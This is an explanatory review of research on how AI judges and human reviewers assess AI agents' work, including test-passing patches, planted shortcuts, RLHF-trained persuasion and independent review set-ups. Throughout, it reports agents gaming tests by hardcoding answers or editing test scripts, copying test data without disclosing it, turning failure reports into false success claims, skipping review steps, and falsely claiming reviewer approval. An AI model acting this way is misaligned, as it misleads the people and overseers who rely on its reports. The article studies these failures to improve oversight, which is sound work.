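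The false acceptance rate varied widely between agents and rose with their ability. The weakest agent fixed 20% of the issues and the strongest 78%. Li compared different agents' failed patches for the same issue, so the issue's difficulty could not explain the difference. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and how readily a judge accepted its failures was 0.76 to 0.87, depending on the judge. Judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half.

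Judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' correct patches, but this increase was smaller, so the difference between the true and false acceptance rates shrank as agents got better. The pattern remained when Li left out empty patches, which every judge rejected, so those patches don't explain it.

A follow-up on eight versions of another agent, OpenHands, found the same association. The average rank correlation across the three judges was 0.94, and a correlation that strong would arise by chance in about one in 10,000 orderings of the eight versions. But Li designed the follow-up after seeing the first results and reused the same 250 issues. The pattern therefore isn't specific to one agent, but it is still unknown whether it holds on other tasks.

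A higher false acceptance rate doesn't always mean more of the accepted work is bad. Suppose a judge accepts 85% of correct patches. One agent succeeds 30% of the time, and the judge accepts 35% of its failures. A better agent succeeds 75% of the time, and the judge accepts 70% of its failures. About half of the first agent's accepted patches will be failures, but only about a fifth of the second's, because the second agent fails much less often.

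This changes if people respond to the better agent by giving it harder work. If the agent then succeeds only 30% of the time and the judge still accepts 70% of its failures, about two thirds of the accepted patches will be failures. These numbers are invented, and Li did not test whether false acceptance rates stay the same when tasks get harder. But Greenblatt says he does keep giving new models work at the edge of what they can do.

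The idea that a strong agent's failures are near misses, and so look right, may not fully explain Li's result. If it did, one might also expect judges to accept more failures on issues that most other agents had solved. Li predicted this after seeing it in a collection of web-browsing runs, where judges accepted about 12% of failures on tasks that no other agent had solved and 23–26% on the rest. With code, however, judges were 38 to 48 points less likely to accept a failed patch if all the other agents had solved the issue than if none had. Perhaps mistakes on easy issues are easier to see, but Li offers no settled explanation. Neither finding shows how close any particular patch came to being correct.

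Some of the judges' apparent errors may be errors in the tests. Tests sometimes reject good patches, for example because they require an exact error message that the issue never mentioned. Li gave another model, GPT-5.5, the project's own fix and the tests, then asked it to assess a sample of patches without telling it the test results. The sample included 175 patches that had failed the tests but that at least two judges had accepted. GPT-5.5 considered 41 of these (23%) correct.

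This doesn't seem to account for the link with ability. GPT-5.5 disputed the test results about as often for weak agents as for strong ones, and adjusting for its verdicts lowered the judges' average false acceptance rates by only two to four points. But GPT-5.5 is also an AI reviewer and may make the same mistakes as the judges. Li has prepared 489 patches for two human reviewers, but neither had labeled any when the current version of the paper appeared.

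Li is the study's only author. The code is in a private repository and the judges' individual verdicts are on Li's own machine, so nobody else can readily check the analysis. Li also used GPT-6 Sol, one of the three judges, extensively to design the study, analyse the data and write the paper. However, the paper lists its changes of plan in detail and reports several failed predictions, so selective reporting is less of a worry. The association is also too large to be easily explained by small choices in the analysis.

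### Rejecting good work

AI reviewers can also be too harsh. Li had four judges assess 1,240 conversations from τ-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench. GPT-5 mini accepted 57% of the failed conversations. GPT-6 Sol accepted only 7% of them, but it also rejected 79% of the successful ones.

One cause was a rule in the simulation's company policy that forbids agents from messaging the customer and using a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke this rule in every conversation, while GPT-4o broke it in fewer than half of its successful retail conversations. The reference outcome depends on the final state of the database, so breaking the rule doesn't affect it. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in about a third of its explanations for rejecting Claude's successful conversations, but never when rejecting GPT-4o's.

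As a result, GPT-6 Sol put GPT-4o 17.8 percentage points ahead of Claude on the retail tasks, even though, judged by the database, GPT-4o was 9 points behind. Someone choosing an agent based on these verdicts would have picked the one that completed fewer tasks.

This was arguably not a mistake, since GPT-6 Sol's instructions as judge required the agent to follow the policy. A company that cares about the rule might even prefer its verdicts. But its ratings tracked completed tasks badly, and removing misleading runs from the data would not fix that, because the cause was unrelated to cheating or overstatement.

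### Does the agent's own account sway the judge?

None of Li's coding results so far depends on what an agent wrote about its work, because the judges saw only the issue and the patch. Greenblatt's explanation does depend on agents' write-ups, which he claims make failed runs look better than they are.

Li tested this with a randomized experiment on 21 of the agents and 100 of the issues. Each judge assessed every patch three times: alone, with the agent's final message about it, and with the same agent's message about a different issue. If agents' accounts of their work sway judges, an agent's message about its patch should make a judge accept more failed patches. The table gives the change compared with the patch alone.

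| Judge | Change in false acceptance rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.5 points | −4.2 to +1.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.5 points | −2.8 to +1.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.6 points | −1.8 to +3.5 |

Each row is based on about 820 failed patches. None of the changes is distinguishable from zero, and two are in the opposite direction from the theory's prediction. The intervals rule out a large average effect, but not an effect of one or two points. Acceptance of correct patches also hardly changed.

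The messages about a different issue also made almost no difference, which is odd because a careful reader would probably be suspicious of a patch for one problem paired with a description of another. The judges most likely based their verdicts on the code and paid little attention to the messages in this setting. If so, the experiment doesn't show that they could recognize a misleading message.

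This experiment is the best evidence against the premise that presentation sways AI reviewers. It deserves more weight than anecdotes because random assignment rules out most other explanations, but three features of the experiment limit how widely its result applies.

The judges could see the whole product. In principle, a reviewer can work out whether a patch fixes the problem from the patch and the project's code. The agent's message adds little, since submitting a patch already implies that the agent thinks it works. A write-up adds much more information when it reports that an experiment ran for six hours or that an exploit worked on the real target, because a reviewer can't learn either from the final code. The reviewer has to find the logs, repeat the work, or believe the agent.

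Li also used the messages the agents happened to write, many of which may have been plain or honest. A few misleading messages could have a strong effect and barely change the average. If 5% of the messages each raised the chance of acceptance by 30 percentage points, the average would rise by only 1.5 points, which is within the intervals for GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol. Gemini 3.5 Flash showed some sign of reacting differently to different agents, but Li compared many subgroups and treats this as something to investigate further.

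Longer work is also harder to check in full. A judge can read a whole patch, but a project of several days may produce hundreds of files, and the write-up will influence which ones the judge opens. An agent could then mislead the judge without persuading it of anything, by not mentioning the place where the problem is. This is an inference from how reviewers work, and nobody seems to have measured it.

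Advani ran a small test of claims that are harder to check from the final product. In customer-service conversations where the agent had admitted failure, GPT-4o rewrote only the closing message, turning it into a confident report of success. For example, a message that a refund needed manual approval became a message that the refund had gone through. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 conversations, or 24%.

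With so few conversations, the true figure could be from about 14% to 39%. Both judges are old models, and the test had no control in which the message was reworded without changing its meaning. But the agent's actions were identical before and after the rewriting, so the judges were reacting to the closing message. It didn't mislead them in about three quarters of the cases.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they tested different changes. Li compared an ordinary message with no message at all. Advani replaced an honest admission with a lie, which removed evidence of failure and added a false claim. A reviewer could be unaffected by routine reassurance and still judge much less accurately when an agent hides something it would otherwise have admitted. Many of Greenblatt's examples involve this kind of concealment, such as the agent that skipped part of a conversion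 and called the result an "additive approach".

There is no good evidence that an AI judge becomes more lenient when an agent's usual summary is added to work the judge can read. A false report may change the verdict when the outcome is recorded outside what the judge reads, such as in a database, but the evidence for this is weak. Neither experiment estimates the effect for research, where the report is often most of what a reviewer has to go on.

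Li's results also suggest that reviewers could overrate an agent's work even without a persuasive write-up. Judges accepted 40% to 66% of a typical agent's failed patches when no message came with them, because the patches themselves looked good enough to pass as successes.

### Cheating that judges can find in the code

AI judges do much better when the evidence of cheating is in a short file and they know what to look for. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 hard problems from programming contests. Each agent worked in a folder that contained most of the test cases and the script that ran them. It could cheat by writing the expected answers into its program, having the program read them from the test file, or changing the script.

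Seven models then judged the submissions from two agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The judges read the problem and the final program, and their prompt listed the main ways to cheat. People reviewed the submissions that a judge or an automatic check had flagged.

On the 145 problems with clear requirements, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no mistakes. GPT-5 made one, flagging an honest program for containing an adjustable setting. On the nine ambiguous problems, where the tests rejected some valid answers or were wrong, every judge made at least three mistakes. Most of GPT-5's were on borderline cases. For example, one program worked out the right answer and then looked up how many decimal places the test required.

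The low rate of false alarms is well supported, since the two agents made 290 submissions on the clear problems and nearly all were honest. The evidence that judges catch cheating is much weaker, because the whole dataset contained 12 cheating submissions and the published breakdown suggests that only about four were on the clear problems. A judge that missed a third of such cases would still have about a one in five chance of catching all four. People also didn't check most of the submissions that nothing had flagged, so a cheat that every method missed would not appear in the figures.

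These judges had an easier job than Li's because they only had to recognise cheating, not work out whether an honest attempt was correct. A program that prints a stored answer for one particular input is easy to spot. More than a third of Claude Code's submissions on the clear problems were honest attempts that failed, and the study didn't test whether a judge would have spotted those failures. A reviewer could therefore reliably catch stored answers and still accept most ordinary failures.

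Gabor and colleagues think contest problems are probably much easier to judge than larger projects. They point to ImpossibleBench, another test of cheating by coding agents, in which AI judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench problems than on contest problems. They also compare their results with METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which involved more complicated tasks. The miss rate was 16.7% in both, but the false alarm rate was 4.6% in METR's evaluation and 1% for GPT-5 as a judge in *EvilGenie*. The matching miss rates may be a coincidence, because one of them is based on only 12 cheating submissions.

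Prasad and colleagues gave the judges in *BAITBENCH*, the test with planted shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, even more help. They told the judges which kind of shortcut each type of task contained and gave them a record of the files the agent had read and written, its final program, its own summary, and its score on the hidden test. The two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on 93.6% of their verdicts, and a third model, GLM-5.2, agreed with each of them about as often.

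The judges could agree closely and still be wrong, and they had evidence that an ordinary reviewer lacks. A shortcut is much easier to detect when a judge can see that an agent's program did very well on the public test and badly on the hidden one. The close agreement still helps in checking for one possible bias, which is leniency towards a judge's own model family. Claude and GPT models were among both the agents and the judges, and Prasad and colleagues found no significant sign of this bias in either judge. Li's results on this were mixed.

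It's hard to tell how much of the judges' success in these two studies came from knowing what to look for, because neither study ran the same judges without the list of cheats. In Greenblatt's experience, reviewers miss much more cheating when nobody has told them what kind to expect. The results are consistent with that, but also with the simpler explanation that the cheating was easy to see.

Advani's results suggest a general warning isn't enough. One version of the prompt told judges to be cautious because agents sometimes claim to have finished when they haven't, but no judge scored above 0.65. With only that warning, the judge still has to work out what a failure would look like in each conversation. A list of specific cheats gives the judge something to search for, but it covers only the cheats someone has thought of.

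Even a specific list helps less when the cheating is hard to see in the final product. In one type of *BAITBENCH* task, the correct answers are random coin flips, so no honest method can reliably beat 50%. Agents often read the public answers and used them to choose between models, so the final program might contain nothing that looks like cheating. Under their instructions, reading the answers did not count as cheating by itself, so the judges had to decide whether it had shaped the result.

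On these tasks, one judge called 11.7% of the runs cheating and the other 21.0%. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.52, compared with 0.87 across all the tasks. Both judges knew about the shortcut and had the hidden test scores, but they still often disagreed about whether the agent had cheated, because that depended on how it had arrived at its program.

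## What human reviewers get wrong

Greenblatt's complaint is mostly about AI reviewers, but a person usually decides what to do with an agent's work, and a misleading write-up can fool people too. Someone paid to check an answer in three minutes is in a very different position from an expert who spends an hour on it or a developer who will have to maintain the code for years.

### A few minutes per answer

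The best-known experiment on hurried reviewers, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), used small models that are now very old. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training a model on people's ratings. Asking people to rate every answer would take too long, so developers usually train a reward model to imitate human ratings, then train the main model to get high scores from it.

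Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five reviewers, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, had three minutes to decide whether the model was right. They had the passage, but not enough time to read it properly. In the other task, a model wrote programs to solve difficult problems, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program. They could run it and write their own tests. Neither group knew whether they were judging the model from before or after the training, and both were paid more for correct judgements.

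After the training, people approved more of the output, but hardly any more of it was correct. Their false acceptance rate rose by 18 to 24 percentage points:

| Task | Rise in approval | False acceptance rate before training | False acceptance rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
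| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The question task is a good test of whether presentation sways reviewers. Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rate only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after the training. Since each question had only two possible answers, the model must have chosen the same wrong one both times, so only its argument changed. When the training used the reward model built for the task, reviewers accepted these wrong answers 41% of the time with the old arguments and 65% of the time with the new ones.

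Before training, the model's arguments sometimes contained obvious contradictions, such as starting in favour of one answer and ending in favour of the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence was more convincing. One reviewer accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had invented. When the model was trained with the reward model built for the task, people misjudged 58.5% of its answers, which is worse than chance.

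The students judging programs mostly relied on a few simple tests. Before the training, a faulty program typically failed the first one. Afterwards, faulty programs were harder to read and could pass all of the three to five tests a student wrote. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, but still made more mistakes in judging them.

The students' ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with each other but only 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If the students were interchangeable, the average of even a huge number of their ratings would have a correlation of only about 0.62 with correctness (0.49 divided by the square root of 0.63), because averaging doesn't remove errors the students share. However, the students rated short programs, not long runs by agents.

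### A challenge to the training result

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious problems with the training on the question task. The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the model being trained could rarely learn which answer was right. The reward model wasn't given the passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right.

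Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while the original model's accuracy had stayed at around 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the original model didn't learn to answer correctly, but probably not the whole original result. They repeated only one of the three set-ups, and not the part with human reviewers.

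An earlier version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They write that cutting text is common when developers have limited computing power, and that they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long documents. They maintain that the misleading behaviour was unintended.

The critics have the stronger argument about ordinary training, since few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer. But the flaws affect how the model learned to write its arguments, and the people judging those arguments had the full passage, so the finding that hurried people accept more wrong answers when the arguments are better still stands. The flawed set-up also resembles a hard-to-check task, because neither model could usually tell which answer was right.

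### Experts rating ideas before anyone tries them

More time and expertise don't help reviewers much if the evidence doesn't exist yet. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) followed up an earlier study in which experts rated research ideas about language models without knowing whether each came from a human researcher or an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experts rated the AI's ideas higher, especially for novelty.

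To find out how the ideas worked in practice, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea, 19 from humans and 24 from AI, on a topic the researcher had chosen. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and wrote short papers about them. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the main method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from, spending an average of 52 minutes on each review. The table gives the average scores out of 10.

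| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. It is significant only if every review counts as a separate data point, which exaggerates the evidence because each project had four or five reviews.

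The scores an idea received before and after someone tried it were mostly only weakly correlated. For excitement about the AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, so the ideas that experts had first found most exciting tended to be rated less exciting after someone had tried them. Choosing AI ideas by their first ratings would therefore have helped little.

Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the larger drop. Researchers who worked on AI ideas spent less time on average (94 hours, compared with 113), but reviewers rated both sets of projects about equally for code quality and how closely they followed the original idea.

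The first group of experts was predicting how good the ideas would turn out to be, so their mistake didn't come from believing a false claim about finished work. The AI's ideas looked better on paper than they were. The final scores were also expert opinions rather than direct measurements of progress, but the second group could see whether the method had worked, while the first group had to guess. Someone who rates an agent's research from a polished summary, without looking at the experiments, is in much the same position as the first group.

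### Developers misjudging their own speed

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial by METR that tested whether developers know how much AI tools help them. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

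Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would reduce the time their tasks took by 24%. After the study, they believed AI had reduced it by 20%. In fact, their tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and those in machine learning 38%.

The developers themselves recorded how long they spent on each task, and those records contradicted their overall impression. They had plenty of expertise and a stake in the result, but they did each task only once, either with AI or without it. A developer who has to maintain bad code will eventually notice its problems, but won't see how long the same task would have taken the other way.

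The slowdown finding is out of date. METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Either group could therefore have had no speedup.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, so the trial lacked many of the tasks where they expected AI to help most. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but can't say how much.

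We therefore can't tell from the second trial whether developers have become better at judging their own speed. People's beliefs can also distort a measurement meant to test those beliefs. In this trial, the developers chose which tasks to submit, so their expectations influenced which ones METR could measure.

### Reviewers who are stricter than the tests

So far, people have been too generous, but they can also find faults that automatic tests miss. In METR's 2025 comparison of tests with human review, an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 tasks from projects in METR's first developer trial and passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's *Research Update* reports that METR's own staff examined 15 of the submissions more closely and found none ready to use.

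Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one got the main function wrong. METR estimated that they needed an average of 26 more minutes of human work, which is a substantial correction for results recorded as successes but also means that the agent had done much of the job. METR's staff also found and excluded several runs in which the agent had looked up the human developer's solution online, which the tests would not have revealed.

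Four passing submissions is a small sample, and METR's staff did not maintain the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) improved on both points. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code.) Four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. The patches were for issues in SWE-bench Verified, the same collection that Li used to test AI judges, and the newest model was Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

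METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that their projects had accepted in the past, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. If all 47 were good, they wrongly rejected 32%. Their objections were often about finishing touches, since they considered about 85% of the human patches at least four fifths of the way to being acceptable.

To allow for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even then, the maintainers' acceptance rates were on average about 24 percentage points below the test results, and METR concluded that they would turn down roughly half of the patches that passed. The adjustment isn't exact. For example, the maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the 68% too high and the AI patches look worse than they were.

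Some of the rejected patches were untidy or didn't follow the project's conventions. Others broke something else in the project or didn't fix the original problem. The agents had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a patch after review, so METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code.

The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and METR found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. Li's AI judges accepted a large share of failed patches. The comparison is rough, because the agents were different and Li's judges only had to decide whether a patch fixed the issue. The maintainers were also much stricter in general, rejecting between half and two thirds of the patches that passed the tests. Still, experienced maintainers clearly accepted failed patches far less often than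 the AI judges did.

### Which measure is the proxy

Wen and colleagues treated the tests as the truth when checking the students' judgments. In METR's studies, it makes more sense to treat the tests as the fallible measure, because the code had a different purpose. Wen's programs only had to solve a puzzle, and the problems had an average of 34 tests each. Nobody was going to use the programs again, so their readability didn't matter. The maintainers in METR's studies were deciding whether to add a patch to a project that people would have to understand and change for years, so tests that check only what the code does weren't enough to make that decision.

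The same patch can succeed for one person and fail for another. Someone who needs a script for a single afternoon may not care about missing documentation, and for them, a maintainer who rejects the patch for that reason is measuring the wrong thing. But if a patch passes the tests without fixing the reported problem, it fails for both of them, and the tests are wrong. Anyone comparing human ratings with test results needs to know why people rejected the work as well as how often.

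Whether to trust a reviewer's rating or the tests also depends on how much time the reviewer has. A student with ten minutes and a few simple tests knows less about a program than a thorough test suite can reveal. A maintainer who knows the project can notice that a patch will cause trouble somewhere the tests don't cover, and having a stake in the project gives them a reason to look. The patches METR used were for old issues and weren't going to be merged, so METR had to imitate that stake by asking the maintainers to review as they normally would.

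None of these experiments isolated the effect of reviewers' time, expertise or stake in the work. Wen and colleagues' reviewers had minutes, little expertise and no lasting stake, while METR's maintainers had more of all three. Each plausibly helps, but the experiments can't show how much. Experience alone may not be enough, since the experienced developers in METR's first trial misjudged something they couldn't observe directly.

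Wen and colleagues' results are good evidence that presentation sways reviewers when they are in a hurry. METR's studies don't test this directly, because nobody varied the description of the patches. METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed automatic tests, which gave them a reason to be generous, but they still rejected many.

### Authors reviewing work on their own question

For open-ended research, there may be no tests, and even an expert from the same field may not know which approaches are worth trying. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, therefore turned to people who had already spent months on the question. They took the main research questions from two unpublished papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, along with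 six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. The original results weren't online yet, so the agents couldn't look them up.

One question was about the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it is meant to handle. One author from each original paper reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas got a 2 (reject) and the paper on tables got a 1 (strong reject).

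The agents had read the literature, run hundreds of experiments, fixed problems with rented computers, and produced complete papers with code to reproduce the results. The reviewers were impressed by the literature reviews and the engineering, and found a few minor results interesting, but they did not think either paper had made substantial progress on its question.

The authors knew where the work could have gone, so they could see that the agents had abandoned promising ideas without testing them fairly. An outside reviewer could see only that the final claims were narrow. The agents' first hypotheses were similar to the ones the authors had started with, but the agents gave up on them after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after about five.

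In the paper on tables, the agent tried a few of the model's internal signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed it, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". He also recognised that some of the work closely followed earlier papers. A reviewer without that background might have mistaken the result for a careful negative finding, which would have been useful if the experiments had supported it.

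Outsiders could have found many of the same faults, though. The agents had to get reviews from other AI models while they worked, and these reviews raised several of the authors' objections, including the hand-picked data and the general conclusion drawn from a few failed signals. But the AI reviewers gave the fatal problems too little weight, listing them alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. The AI reviewers usually returned a "weak reject", which was milder than either author's verdict.

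One outside AI reviewing tool was much more lenient than the other reviewers and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave its recommendation too much weight and cited it in their final reports. A person reading only those reports would have learned that an independent reviewer liked the work, although most of the other reviews were negative.

Human experts can also be unreliable when they review papers. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. No conference committee reviewed the agents' two papers, so it is unknown whether Kirgis and colleagues were harsher than outside reviewers would have been. Both papers were over the page limit and very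 hard to read, so a conference might well have rejected them before considering the research.

The authors may also have been biased, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Several of the researchers who ran the study were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. These biases are less likely to explain the rejections alone, since the agents' own AI reviewers did not accept a draft in any round of revision. But the study had two bad papers and no good ones, so Kirgis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised poor research or would have rejected anything.

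Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code for both papers and found no attempt to hide or misrepresent experiments to get a better result. Five times, a helper agent invented or misreported something, but the main agent, which had instructions to check the helpers' work, caught it each time. The agents gave up attractive claims when their experiments didn't support them, and a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol also reported a negative result honestly. These runs count against the idea that agents almost always oversell their work on hard research tasks. But they don't show whether the same authors would have caught a paper with convincing but fabricated results.

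Each test of whether reviewers' ratings match an agent's actual progress needs an unpublished question, an agent with days to work on it, and an expert who already knows the subject and is willing to spend days on the review. This is why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers.

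## Checks that do not rely on the agent's account

An expert who already knows the subject can't spend days on every run. A faster approach is to change what the reviewer checks, so that a misleading write-up has less influence on the rating. Telling the agent to be honest is even easier, but it doesn't work well enough. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 language models 200 tasks with problems such as broken tools or mismatched information sources. The agents often guessed results, ran simulations nobody had asked for or made up files, and prompts meant to prevent this reduced it only a little.

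### Independent review

In an independent review, the person who wants the work starts the reviewer and writes its instructions. The worker agent doesn't do this because agents that brief their own reviewers sometimes ask for a gentler review. The reviewer examines the code, data and logs and records what it thinks the run achieved before it reads the write-up and compares the two. It also has a list of the kinds of cheating to look for. It reports directly to the person because agents in real coding sessions have sometimes falsely claimed that a review agent approved their work.

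There is little direct evidence that the order of reading matters. In Li's randomised test, adding the agent's message to a patch hardly changed the judges' verdicts. The order may matter more in a project too large to read in full. A reviewer who starts without the write-up also takes longer to work out where things are and may misread something that an honest explanation would have clarified.

Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research gives the fullest account of building such checks. He started with written instructions to work thoroughly and overcome the bias towards stopping early, but the agent often didn't follow them. It helped somewhat to add an exit checklist that made the agent review whether it had followed the instructions, and it helped more to require the agent to start a reviewer agent. But the agent didn't follow the checklist properly until he also made it declare the task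 complete before stopping, and even that didn't always work.

Each version had loopholes. The agent would fix a few problems from one step of the checklist and then skip the remaining steps, so Greenblatt made it repeat the whole list from the top. It would also document a problem instead of fixing it. If he gave it a budget, it used the budget as an excuse to stop, so he suggests setting the budget higher than he would otherwise want.

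It also helped to have the planning agent, rather than the worker, decide what remained to be done. The planning agent reviewed each result and added a task for anything missing. A new worker, with none of the earlier conversation in its context window, often did that task. Greenblatt sometimes had several agents compete on a task and a reviewer choose the best result, although a cheating run does the most damage in that kind of selection.

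These checks slowed the work and added bloat. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made the results worse overall because the agent spent too long on unproductive steps. Without one, though, it skipped parts of the task. Greenblatt settled on a shorter checklist with separate checks by other agents. He says his final set-up mostly fixes the problem of unfinished work, though the worker's claims still partly mislead the reviewers.

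He estimates that, in the worst cases, prompting and review together resolved about 80% of one aspect of the problem and 50% of a related one, though these figures are impressions rather than measurements. He had tailored the prompts and review to the specific faults he had seen, and he expects a general-purpose version to do less well.

Agents' work can adapt to the reviews it goes through, so it makes sense to keep one reviewer out of the project until the end, with the agents never seeing its instructions or verdicts. This would help only in part, because different reviewers can miss the same problems.

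### Scoring each run twice

A second approach gives each run two scores. One is the score a user would normally look at, which the agent may be able to inflate, and the other comes from a more robust test. The difference shows how much the usual score exaggerates:

gap = gameable score − robust score

The robust score is a better basis than the gap for choosing between runs, since a run that scores 30% on both tests has no gap but isn't good. The gap helps show how far to trust the gameable score on similar tasks where the robust test would be too expensive.

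One developer proposed this design after an AI assistant copied failing test cases into a prompt it was supposed to improve. The developer wrote a small proof of concept to see whether other models did the same. In it, a user has a prompt that makes a language model sort messages into spam and legitimate mail. The prompt includes a few worked examples and scores about 75% on 20 test messages. The user pastes those messages into the conversation and asks for about ten more examples, different from the existing ones, to improve the prompt.

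An assistant can cheat by using the test messages as the new examples. The score will rise because the answers are now in the prompt, but the classifier may be no better at recognising other spam. After the first reply, the user says that some examples look identical to the test cases and asks for new ones. Each of four models went through this exchange 20 times.

| Model | Runs that copied test messages | Copying runs that disclosed it | Copying runs that copied again after the correction |
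|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 20 | 2 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 15 of 20 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

The models disclosed the copying in only 2 of the 26 runs where it happened, so reading the reply would rarely have warned the user. In one of the repeat cases, the assistant promised ten "genuinely new" examples but supplied the test set again. Comparing the examples with the test messages revealed the copying regardless of what the assistant wrote.

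The two clean results are less certain than they look. A model that copies in 14% of runs would still have about a one in twenty chance of never copying in 20 runs. Sonnet 5 also wrote examples that closely followed the pattern of the test messages without repeating them, which could inflate the score too.

The developer acknowledges that the experiment counted copying but didn't measure the gap. Measuring it would require running each new prompt on both the 20 test messages and a set of unseen ones. Suppose the original prompt gets 15 of the 20 right, and the assistant copies the five it gets wrong into the new prompt. The new prompt might then score 100% on the test messages and still 75% on unseen ones, a gap of 25 points. But if the copied messages also helped the classifier with unseen messages, it might score 85% on those, and the gap would be only 15 points. Five messages are copied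 in both cases, so the gap can't be worked out from that count alone.

The unseen set would also have to be much larger. If the true accuracy is 75%, chance alone typically moves the score by about 10 percentage points with 20 messages, but only about 2 with 400.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap on 30 programming tasks. They ranged from a program that reads a common data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. Agents could see the tests that checked each feature separately, but not the tests that used several features together. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering results one at a time, while a hidden test needed all three in one query. The written specification already required these combinations, and the reference solutions passed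 both sets of tests.

The agents got nearly full marks on the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code's average gap between the two scores was roughly 43 to 48 points, depending on how it searched for solutions. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000 lines, where at least one program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. The 90th percentile of the gaps grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

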